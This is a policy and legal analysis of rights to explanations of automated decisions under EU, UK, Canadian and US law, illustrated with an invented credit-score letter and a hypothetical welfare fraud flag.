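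Under this arrangement, CK gets a short account she can read, while an authority can get the formula and check whether that account is true. This depends on the authority having staff who can do the check and being willing to use them. OQ's regional authority rejected her complaint because it saw no proof that SCHUFA had broken the rules.

### What the customer's answer might say

An invented formula shows what CK could reasonably expect, since the judgment doesn't include the agency's real one. Suppose the agency grades four facts about her from 0 to 10, multiplies each grade by 10 and by a weight, and adds up the results. In this example, the phone company requires a score of at least 65.

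| Fact | Grade | Points with equal weights | Weight actually used | Points with actual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 9 | 22.5 | 10% | 9 |
| Time at her address | 9 | 22.5 | 10% | 9 |
| Record of unpaid debts | 10 | 25 | 20% | 20 |
| Neighbourhood | 4 | 10 | 60% | 24 |
| Total | | 80 | | 62 |

With equal weights she would have passed easily, but the agency actually gave most of the weight to her neighbourhood. The CJEU said that if the "actual" profile differed from the result the agency had given CK, the agency would have to explain the difference. A sufficient answer might read:

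> A computer program gave you a credit score of 62, and the phone company requires 65. The program used your age, how long you have lived at your address, your record of unpaid debts and your neighbourhood. Your neighbourhood counted for 60% of the score and accounts for 36 of the 38 points you lost. With a neighbourhood grade of 5 instead of 4, you would have scored 68 and passed. Better grades for the other three facts would not have been enough. The phone company did not use the rating of 80 that we sent you earlier, which gave all four facts equal weight. You can ask us to correct your data, ask for a person to review the decision, and tell that person why you disagree.

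This letter contains the facts that affected the result, the difference that would have changed it and an explanation of the earlier contradiction, but no formula. If an authority decided that the exact weights were a trade secret, the agency could instead write that her neighbourhood counted for more than the other three facts together. CK should also ask for a copy of her data, which is a separate right under Article 15, in case the agency has the wrong address for her.

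The agency might not know that the phone company requires 65 points. It could then tell CK how living in a different neighbourhood would have changed her score, but not whether she would have got the contract. The SCHUFA ruling makes the agency responsible for explaining the score, so the two companies would have to share information to give her a complete answer.

The sentence about the neighbourhood could also mislead CK. If she moved to an area with a grade of 5, she would gain six points but lose nine because her time at her address would restart from zero, leaving her with a score of 59. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes a related problem, in which a loan applicant assumes that a counterfactual will still hold when she is two years older, although a complex model may not behave so predictably.

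Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which means getting a different decision next time, from contesting a decision already made. The Court wanted explanations to help people contest decisions, but the counterfactuals it suggested are better suited to recourse. If CK is told "You would have passed with a better neighbourhood", she learns what would have changed the result, but not whether the agency was entitled to count her neighbourhood. The weights help her more with that question, because they give her a specific practice to object to.

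A weighted sum is easy to explain in a letter. If the agency used a large neural network, it couldn't describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" as exactly. It would have to rely on SHAP values or counterfactuals, which have known weaknesses. An authority could at least ask for all the counterfactuals that require equally small changes, not just one the company chose.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

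Regulators don't always need to judge the quality of an explanation. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its treatment of drivers on its ride-hailing platform. The French regulator, the CNIL, cooperated on the case. According to its notice *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and blocked drivers with low customer ratings either temporarily or permanently. The Dutch authority found that no human was involved in these decisions. Blocked drivers can't earn anything on the platform, so the effect was clearly significant.

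Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the regulator also criticised Uber for not informing drivers adequately. The fine would be the second-largest yet under the GDPR. Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews.

A French human rights organisation filed the original complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CK's case was also slow, with more than five years between the Austrian court's first ruling and the CJEU's answer. She had presumably found another phone company by then, so the threat of a large fine may do more for future customers than the right to an explanation did for her.

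### Two newer European rights

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions made entirely by computer, or scores that largely determine what someone else does. Two newer laws also cover decisions in which a human is meaningfully involved.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect | A check on whether a consumer can repay credit involves automated processing of personal data | An organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
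| What the person can get | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | An explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the processing | The lender | The organisation using the system |
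| Start date | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | Uncertain: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 |

The credit directive is the easiest to use because it applies if automated processing was involved. An applicant doesn't have to prove that the computer decided alone or that the lender relied strongly on a score. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. She relies on the national law that implements the directive, and the wording may differ between countries. The directive probably wouldn't have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract isn't a credit agreement, though one that lets a customer pay for a handset in instalments might be.

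Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision. It applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, public benefits, credit, policing and migration, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, therefore concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, where the directive takes precedence. By the same reasoning, Article 86 should matter most when a human decides with the help of AI, such as a manager who rejects a job applicant after reading a program's assessment.

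The start date of Article 86 is uncertain because the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk AI. Those rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The later date is irrelevant to Article 86, which doesn't cover a system just because it is part of a regulated product.

It is less clear whether the December 2027 date applies to Article 86. The postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, whose general start date was 2 August 2026, so people may already have the right. However, Article 86 refers to "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the provision that classifies listed systems as high-risk was postponed. A company could therefore argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet. A rejected applicant could reply that Annex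 III already exists and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The company's argument seems slightly stronger, so people probably can't count on this right before December 2027.

Neither new right does much for people injured by a safety-critical system. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in road traffic management and the supply of water, gas and electricity. It also doesn't cover a stroke detector sold as a medical device, unless the detector has a listed use as well. One listed use is deciding which emergency patients to treat first, so a hospital might have to explain a patient's place in the queue but not the diagnosis. A cyclist injured by a self-driving car that failed to recognise them would have to rely on accident investigators or a lawsuit for an explanation.

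### Britain's different course

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since changed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Britain now allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, whereas the EU prohibits them unless an exception applies.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. An employee who clicks "approve" on every score would probably not be meaningfully involved.

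Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use particularly sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. These decisions generally require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal basis. A hospital therefore can't automate a significant decision about a patient's treatment as freely as a shop can automate a decision about store credit.

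Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22D allows the government to add detail by regulation, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

None of the four articles uses the word "explanation". "Information about the decision" could mean the reasons for it, but an organisation might argue that it only has to tell someone the outcome and that a computer made the decision. The safeguards would then be of little use, since a person who doesn't know the reasons can't say much against them. The CJEU relied on this last point in CK's case.

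A British customer in CK's position could use the UK's version of Article 15, which still gives a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The CJEU decided both credit cases after Britain had left the EU, so British courts may consider them but don't have to follow them. It is therefore uncertain whether the customer could demand an explanation like the one in the letter, or whether a credit agency's score counts as a decision.

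### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Górski argues that even a good technical explanation doesn't meet the law's needs, because it describes the process that led to a decision rather than the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but she doesn't have to describe which neurons fired while she considered the case. Nor can she justify a ruling just by citing an expert witness's conclusion. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency should meet the same standard.

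In studies Górski worked on, lawyers who saw the output of LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM weren't sure how to interpret it. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but the tools showed them text with some passages highlighted. Tax lawyers also found such explanations completely unlike what they normally worked with. Górski calls technical explanations given on their own a "regulatory fiction", because a company can formally comply while its customer learns nothing useful.

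The imaginary letter to CK illustrates the gap. It explains that her neighbourhood lowered her score, but not why a neighbourhood should count for 60%. German law shows what a justification might involve. A company may use a score like SCHUFA's only if the data are demonstrably relevant, according to a recognised statistical method. The score can't rest on addresses alone, and the company must tell people beforehand if it will use their address. If CK lived in Germany, she could ask for evidence that people in her neighbourhood really do pay their bills less often. (The court that referred the SCHUFA case seriously doubted that this German law was compatible with the GDPR.)

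The CJEU's ruling in CK's case addresses part of Górski's criticism because it requires companies to do more than hand over a formula. The national rulings Górski describes predate it. In one, an Amsterdam court required a company to disclose only the overall weights of the factors, not how they had affected the individual. Official EU guidelines also ask companies to justify their use of each category of data by explaining why they consider it relevant.

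A more serious objection is that a justification can be convincing even if it has nothing to do with how the system reached its decision. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its model uses postcode as a substitute for ethnicity. An employee could still write a convincing letter citing the applicant's modest income and the bank's duty to lend responsibly. An applicant who asked only for a justification might never find out about the postcode. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" also sounded reasonable, so it matters that the CJEU insisted on an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". An applicant therefore needs both a true account of what the model did and the reasons why the lender is entitled to decide that way.

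But she may not be the right person to assess all of it. Huang and Grote use "justification" for the question of whether an organisation should use a model at all. Answering it requires statistical expertise, and they think the developers and the organisation should have to prove that the model is reliable. The public is entitled to an assurance that experts have checked it, much as people rely on scientists to check each other's work. The explanation given to an individual can then focus on possible errors in her own case. This division of labour seems sensible, but it works only if someone actually checks the model.

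Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, propose a technical way to combine explanation and justification. A program can represent a past legal case as one rule that favours the claimant, another that favours the defendant, and a third that determines which of them takes priority. It can then present its conclusion as arguments and counterarguments that a lawyer could challenge one at a time. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that nobody has yet properly tested the approach in courts. The arguments would also be a faithful explanation only if the system really used them to reach its decisions. If developers added them to a finished neural network, they would be another post-hoc explanation.

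Górski suggests that a language model could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep it from making things up. This would be cheap, and the letters would probably be easier to read than most letters from banks. But a language model given only the equal weights in CK's case could write an equally fluent letter about them, so someone would still have to check the letter against a record of the calculation.

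## Guidance for public bodies and regulated firms

Even where someone clearly has a right to an explanation, the law doesn't tell the official or bank employee writing it what to include. Governments first approached this with lists of principles, several of which the Royal Society collected in an annex to its briefing. In 2019 the OECD said that people harmed by an AI system's output should be able to challenge that output, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. An EU expert group wanted timely explanations suited to the audience wherever AI significantly affects people's lives. The UK government told its own data teams to make their work transparent and accountable.

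Suppose a welfare agency's model flags a claim as possibly fraudulent, and an officer suspends the payments. All three bodies would presumably want the claimant to be told why. But their principles don't settle whether she should hear about the flag before or after the payments stop, or whether "the factors" means the two that mattered most or all 40. They also don't settle who checks that the explanation is true, or what the agency should do if an honest answer would help fraudsters. The EU group accepted that nobody can fully explain some black boxes, and suggested making them traceable and open to audit instead.

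### Six explanations of one fraud flag

In 2017 an independent review recommended that the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, develop a practical framework, and the government assigned them the work in 2018. Their guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, came out in 2020, after the citizens' juries. It covers decisions that AI supports as well as those AI makes alone. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code.

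The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation. For most of them, an organisation can explain both the process (how it built and runs the system) and the outcome in one person's case. The table applies the six types to the fraud flag. In this invented case, the model flagged the claimant because two other people's benefits go into the same bank account as hers and because she changed address three times in a year.

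| Type | What the agency could say about its process | What it could say about her case |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why it chose a model whose reasons staff can check | The shared account and the changes of address raised her score most |
| Responsibility | Which team runs the model and which company built it | Whom to contact for a human review, and how long it will take |
| Data | Where the training records came from and how staff checked them | Which of her records the model used, and their sources |
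| Fairness | How staff tested whether some groups get more false flags | Whether the model treated her like others in her position |
| Safety and performance | How often flags turn out to be right | Whether the model works well on claims like hers |
| Impact | What harm staff expected from wrongly stopping payments | What the suspension means for her rent, and where to get help |

The ICO recommends starting with rationale and responsibility, since most people want to know what happened and who is in charge. It suggests giving the rest in layers, so that a claimant first gets a short letter and can ask for more. The claimant should also be able to discuss the decision with a competent person.

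A rationale has to be more than the model's output. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* gives the example of a fraud detector that outputs the distance between one person's transactions and other people's. Telling a claimant that her distance is 4.2 would not explain the result to her. The agency would have to say which of her transactions were unusual and whose transactions they were compared with.

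The officer also has to check that the reason makes sense for this person. The ICO points out that most of these systems find correlations, not causes. Frequent moves may be more common among fraudsters, but they are also common among people escaping a violent partner. The shared account might belong to a sister who handles the family's money. The claimant is most likely to know this, which is a good reason to tell her what the model relied on before anyone stops her payments.

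Five contextual factors help an organisation decide what to include: the domain, the impact on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience. In the fraud case, most of them favour a full and early explanation. The domain is public benefits, where people expect to be able to appeal. The impact may be a missed rent payment. The data describe her circumstances, which she can correct, unlike the facts in a brain scan. The decision is urgent for her but usually not for the agency, which can often wait a week for her reply. The audience may include people who are ill or don't read English well.

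The guidance also has four principles: be transparent, be accountable, consider the context, and reflect on the system's impact. These are about as vague as the OECD's. The list of six types of explanation is more useful, because an auditor can check which types are missing from a letter.

Agencies are probably most tempted to leave out the safety and performance type of explanation. Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claims, of which 3,000 are fraudulent, and its model flags 60% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It then makes 1,800 correct flags and 4,850 false ones, so about 73% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. An officer who doesn't know this figure will probably treat a flag as strong evidence. The figure also gives a claimant a better argument against the suspension than any list of factors would.

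Under the ICO's guidance, an organisation that uses a black box should make sure its explanation tools give a reliable and accurate picture of the system's behaviour. Researchers don't know how to guarantee this for a large neural network, and the common tools fail some tests of reliability and accuracy. The agency could avoid the problem by choosing a points score, and the ICO tells organisations to consider the domain and the potential impact when they choose a model.

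Many agencies buy their systems instead of building them. Under the guidance, the buyer still has the main responsibility for ensuring that the system can produce an explanation. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks the law lets developers pass too much liability on to the organisations that use their products. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm. A small council can't see inside a company's model, so until the law changes, its best chance of getting the information it needs is to require it in the contract.

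### How much to tell a suspected fraudster

Someone who knows why a model flags people may be able to avoid being flagged. The ICO's *Benefits and risks* calls this gaming and says it matters in fraud detection. It also warns that an explanation can reveal other people's data. The agency can't tell the claimant who else's benefits go into the shared account without exposing the other two claimants. For such data, the ICO tells organisations to assess the risk in advance and record how much detail they consider safe to give.

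Some facts are riskier to disclose than others. If a flag comes from a mismatch between a claimant's stated income and her employer's tax return, telling her carries little risk, because she can't change what her employer reports. If the agency reveals that it flags any bank account with three or more claims, a gang will use two claims per account, but the agency can tell a claimant that her account was shared without mentioning the number. Changes of address are the hardest case, because a fraudster can easily stop reporting them, yet an honest claimant most needs to hear about them because they are the weakest evidence against her.

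Because secrecy also spares agencies criticism, they may overestimate the risk that people will adapt their behaviour to a published model. The Dutch government cited this risk when it refused to publish the risk model behind SyRI, a system that linked public records to look for benefit and tax fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked.

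In 2024 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions released an internal analysis of a model that flags universal credit claims for investigation. The analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the department withheld details such as which age groups the model wrongly picked out, saying that fraudsters could use them to game the system. Secrecy makes some sense against gangs that invent false identities, but much less for ordinary claimants, who can't change their age. It also prevented the people affected from finding out that the model was more likely to be wrong about them.

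A court or regulator could still check the full model in confidence, as with trade secrets.

### When a person only approves the result

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* calls it the ICO's first detailed interpretation of Britain's new rules, which entitle people to "information about" these decisions.

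The ICO interprets this phrase broadly in its draft guidance. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that organisations would have to tell people enough to understand the decision and the "specific aspects of their case" that influenced it. Repeating the privacy notice wouldn't be enough. So an agency that once told all claimants "we use automated tools to detect fraud" would still have to tell this claimant that the shared account and the addresses influenced the decision. A court could disagree with the ICO, but an organisation that sends only the outcome would now be taking a risk.

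The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists three separate duties to inform people. The right to be informed applies when an organisation collects a person's data, or soon after it gets the data from elsewhere. The right of access applies when the person asks, and the safeguards apply to an actual decision about them. An organisation can't meet all three duties with one document, because it collects the data before it makes the decision.

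The safeguards cover only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so their reach depends on what counts as "meaningful". In earlier guidance on AI, the ICO said that a reviewer's involvement must be active and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and should weigh it alongside other information. An officer who reads the claimant's file, phones her and can clear the flag without a manager's permission probably passes this test, while one who sees only a red flag and an "approve" button fails it.

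An organisation can also use the results to check how much its officers contribute to decisions. In the invented example, only 27% of flags are correct. If officers uphold 95% of the 6,650 flags, at least 4,500 honest people lose their payments, and the officers are adding very little. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that, because officers would be right to uphold most flags from a very accurate model. The agency therefore needs to investigate a random sample of flags independently to find out how often the model is right. Training should help, and the ICO wants it to cover both automation bias and excessive distrust of machines. But experiments on doctors suggest that knowing a system's reasons often isn't enough to stop people accepting its mistakes.

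The ICO spoke to about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded many of the employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* adds that the ICO found serious weaknesses in safeguards, risk assessments and transparency.

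An employer can easily fail to notice that a program is making decisions on its own. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, a program scores them, and a manager interviews the top 100 and hires one. The manager would truthfully say that the program only supports her decision, but it rejected the other 900 applicants without anyone looking at them. If the employer doesn't recognise this, it won't tell those applicants how to contest the result or offer them a human review. About 30 employers are too few to show how common the mistake is, and the ICO said only that it was "likely", but it could also happen outside recruitment. At a welfare agency whose officers look only at flagged claims, the program alone decides the rest, although those claimants keep their money.

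The new safeguards have applied since February, but organisations still have only draft or out-of-date detailed advice on how to meet them. The 2020 guidance has been under review since the law changed in June 2025, and the ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. Regulations that came into force on 12 May also require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* expected later in the year. Courts must take such a code into account where it is relevant, so it would carry more weight than the 2020 guidance. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes both the new guidance and the code as forthcoming.

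The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September 2026, calling for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator because the existing rules are "patchy and confused" and no single body coordinates them. It also found that people often don't know that AI is affecting them, which is a problem for any system that relies on them to ask for explanations. Some governments have tried to solve this by making agencies publish information in advance.

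### What agencies must do in Britain, Canada and the United States

In Britain, the main instrument for public bodies is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Government departments must publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The record covers what the tool does, why the department uses it, what data it relies on and how staff use the output. A journalist or charity can use it to discover that a fraud model exists and ask how well it works. The record does not explain individual decisions, such as why a claimant's payments stopped.

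Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more demanding, and its requirements increase with the possible harm. Before using a system, a federal agency answers a published questionnaire, which assigns it one of four impact levels. Level I covers effects that are slight and easy to reverse, and level IV those that are severe and permanent. As first issued in 2019, the directive had these requirements, among others:

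| Impact level | Explanation | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | General information on common results, such as a web page of questions and answers | Not required |
| II | On request, when the agency refuses a benefit or service | Not required |
| III and IV | Automatically, with any refusal | A person makes the final decision |

The government has amended the directive several times since and specified in more detail what an explanation should contain. The grading is sensible because it makes agencies put the most effort into the decisions that can hurt people most. Its weakness is that each agency fills in the questionnaire itself and has an interest in a low score. Agencies must publish the results, which limits this problem because outsiders can see the answers and object. For the fraud flag, they could ask why an agency had described several months without income as easy to reverse.

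The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a different approach in 2021, with four principles for the systems themselves:

- *Explanation*: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- *Meaningful*: the people it is for can understand them.
- *Explanation accuracy*: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

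These principles are voluntary. They separate clarity from accuracy, which most guidance on writing to the public treats as one, so an agency that follows them has to test whether people understand an explanation and whether it accurately describes how the system works. The principle on knowledge limits is also unusual because it sometimes calls for the system to make no decision. For example, a fraud model trained on claims from single people should send a claim from a family of six to an officer without scoring it.

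Federal agencies are bound by a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Its rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who run them, and give people access to human review and appeal where appropriate. The previous administration's memorandum also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The 2025 memorandum has no equivalent requirement, so someone may have the right to appeal a decision without knowing that AI contributed to it.

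The American and Canadian rules therefore differ most in what happens after a refusal. A Canadian agency with a level III system has to explain the decision to the person in writing, while an American agency has to be ready to respond if the person appeals. Testing and monitoring may well prevent more wrongful refusals than letters do, but they don't help people whose wrongful refusals the tests missed.

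### Lenders, insurers and banks

Financial regulators worry that opaque models will lead firms to treat customers unfairly, or lead banks to misjudge their risks and fail. The first worry calls for explanations to customers, and the second for explanations to the firm's own managers and supervisors.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has long said it won't write special rules for AI. It applies existing ones, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers and communicate with them in a way they can understand. Firms liked this approach in principle but struggled to work out what the rules meant for new uses of AI, and a parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026.

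On 19 October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and from schemes in which firms test AI with its help. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) reports that the examples fall under three headings: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Explainability has no heading of its own, so a lender has to infer how much to explain from its other duties, for instance by asking whether a refused customer could understand the decision. LawFuel expects closer supervision, so it advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

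Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects, and sees a gap in the accountability of senior managers. Under British rules, a named manager can be personally responsible for failures in her area if she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent them. If her bank uses a model that nobody can fully explain, she would want to know whether testing and monitoring it is enough. Examples of good practice are easier to update than rules, but they can't assure her that it is.

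The FCA has also looked at whether explanations help consumers. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) describes research on AI-assisted lending that considered whether people could recognise errors. The FCA asked for more work on how explanations affect consumers and on other ways of presenting them. Its position is more cautious than American law, which has required lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons since the 1970s. This requirement applies to lenders that use neural networks, however hard it is to establish the reasons.

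The revised guideline on model risk from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Known as E-23, it covers all the models a bank or insurer uses, including AI. Firms have to keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk, and review and monitor the riskier ones more strictly. A model that is complex or acts with little supervision should get more scrutiny than a simple one. Canada's directive for public agencies uses similar grading, but agencies following it write a letter to the claimant, while firms following E-23 prepare a file for an internal reviewer.

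*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, considers what supervisors should do when a model can't meet the usual standards for explainability. Most rules on model risk were written when banks used simpler models, and they implicitly assume that someone can explain the results. The paper notes that post-hoc explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, so requiring them may produce paperwork without much understanding. It also argues that strict requirements could keep banks from using models that measure risk better. Supervisors could accept less explainable models if they perform better and the bank has other safeguards, such as good data controls, close monitoring and human oversight.

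For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, the paper suggests allowing complex AI only for certain types of risk, or setting an output floor. Suppose the standard formula requires £100 million of capital and the bank's neural network estimates that £60 million is enough. With a floor of 72.5%, the figure in the international Basel rules, the bank must hold £72.5 million. The floor works even if nobody understands the network, because it limits the damage a wrong estimate can do. Europe's aviation regulator reasoned in much the same way when it barred machine learning from the most critical software.

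This works because the supervisor is concerned with the bank's total losses, in which individual mistakes can cancel out. Neither this cancelling nor a capital floor helps a borrower whom the model wrongly refused. A bank in the EU could satisfy its supervisor with limits and monitoring and still owe her an explanation. For a large neural network, that explanation would probably rest on the same post-hoc methods that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider too unreliable to insist on.
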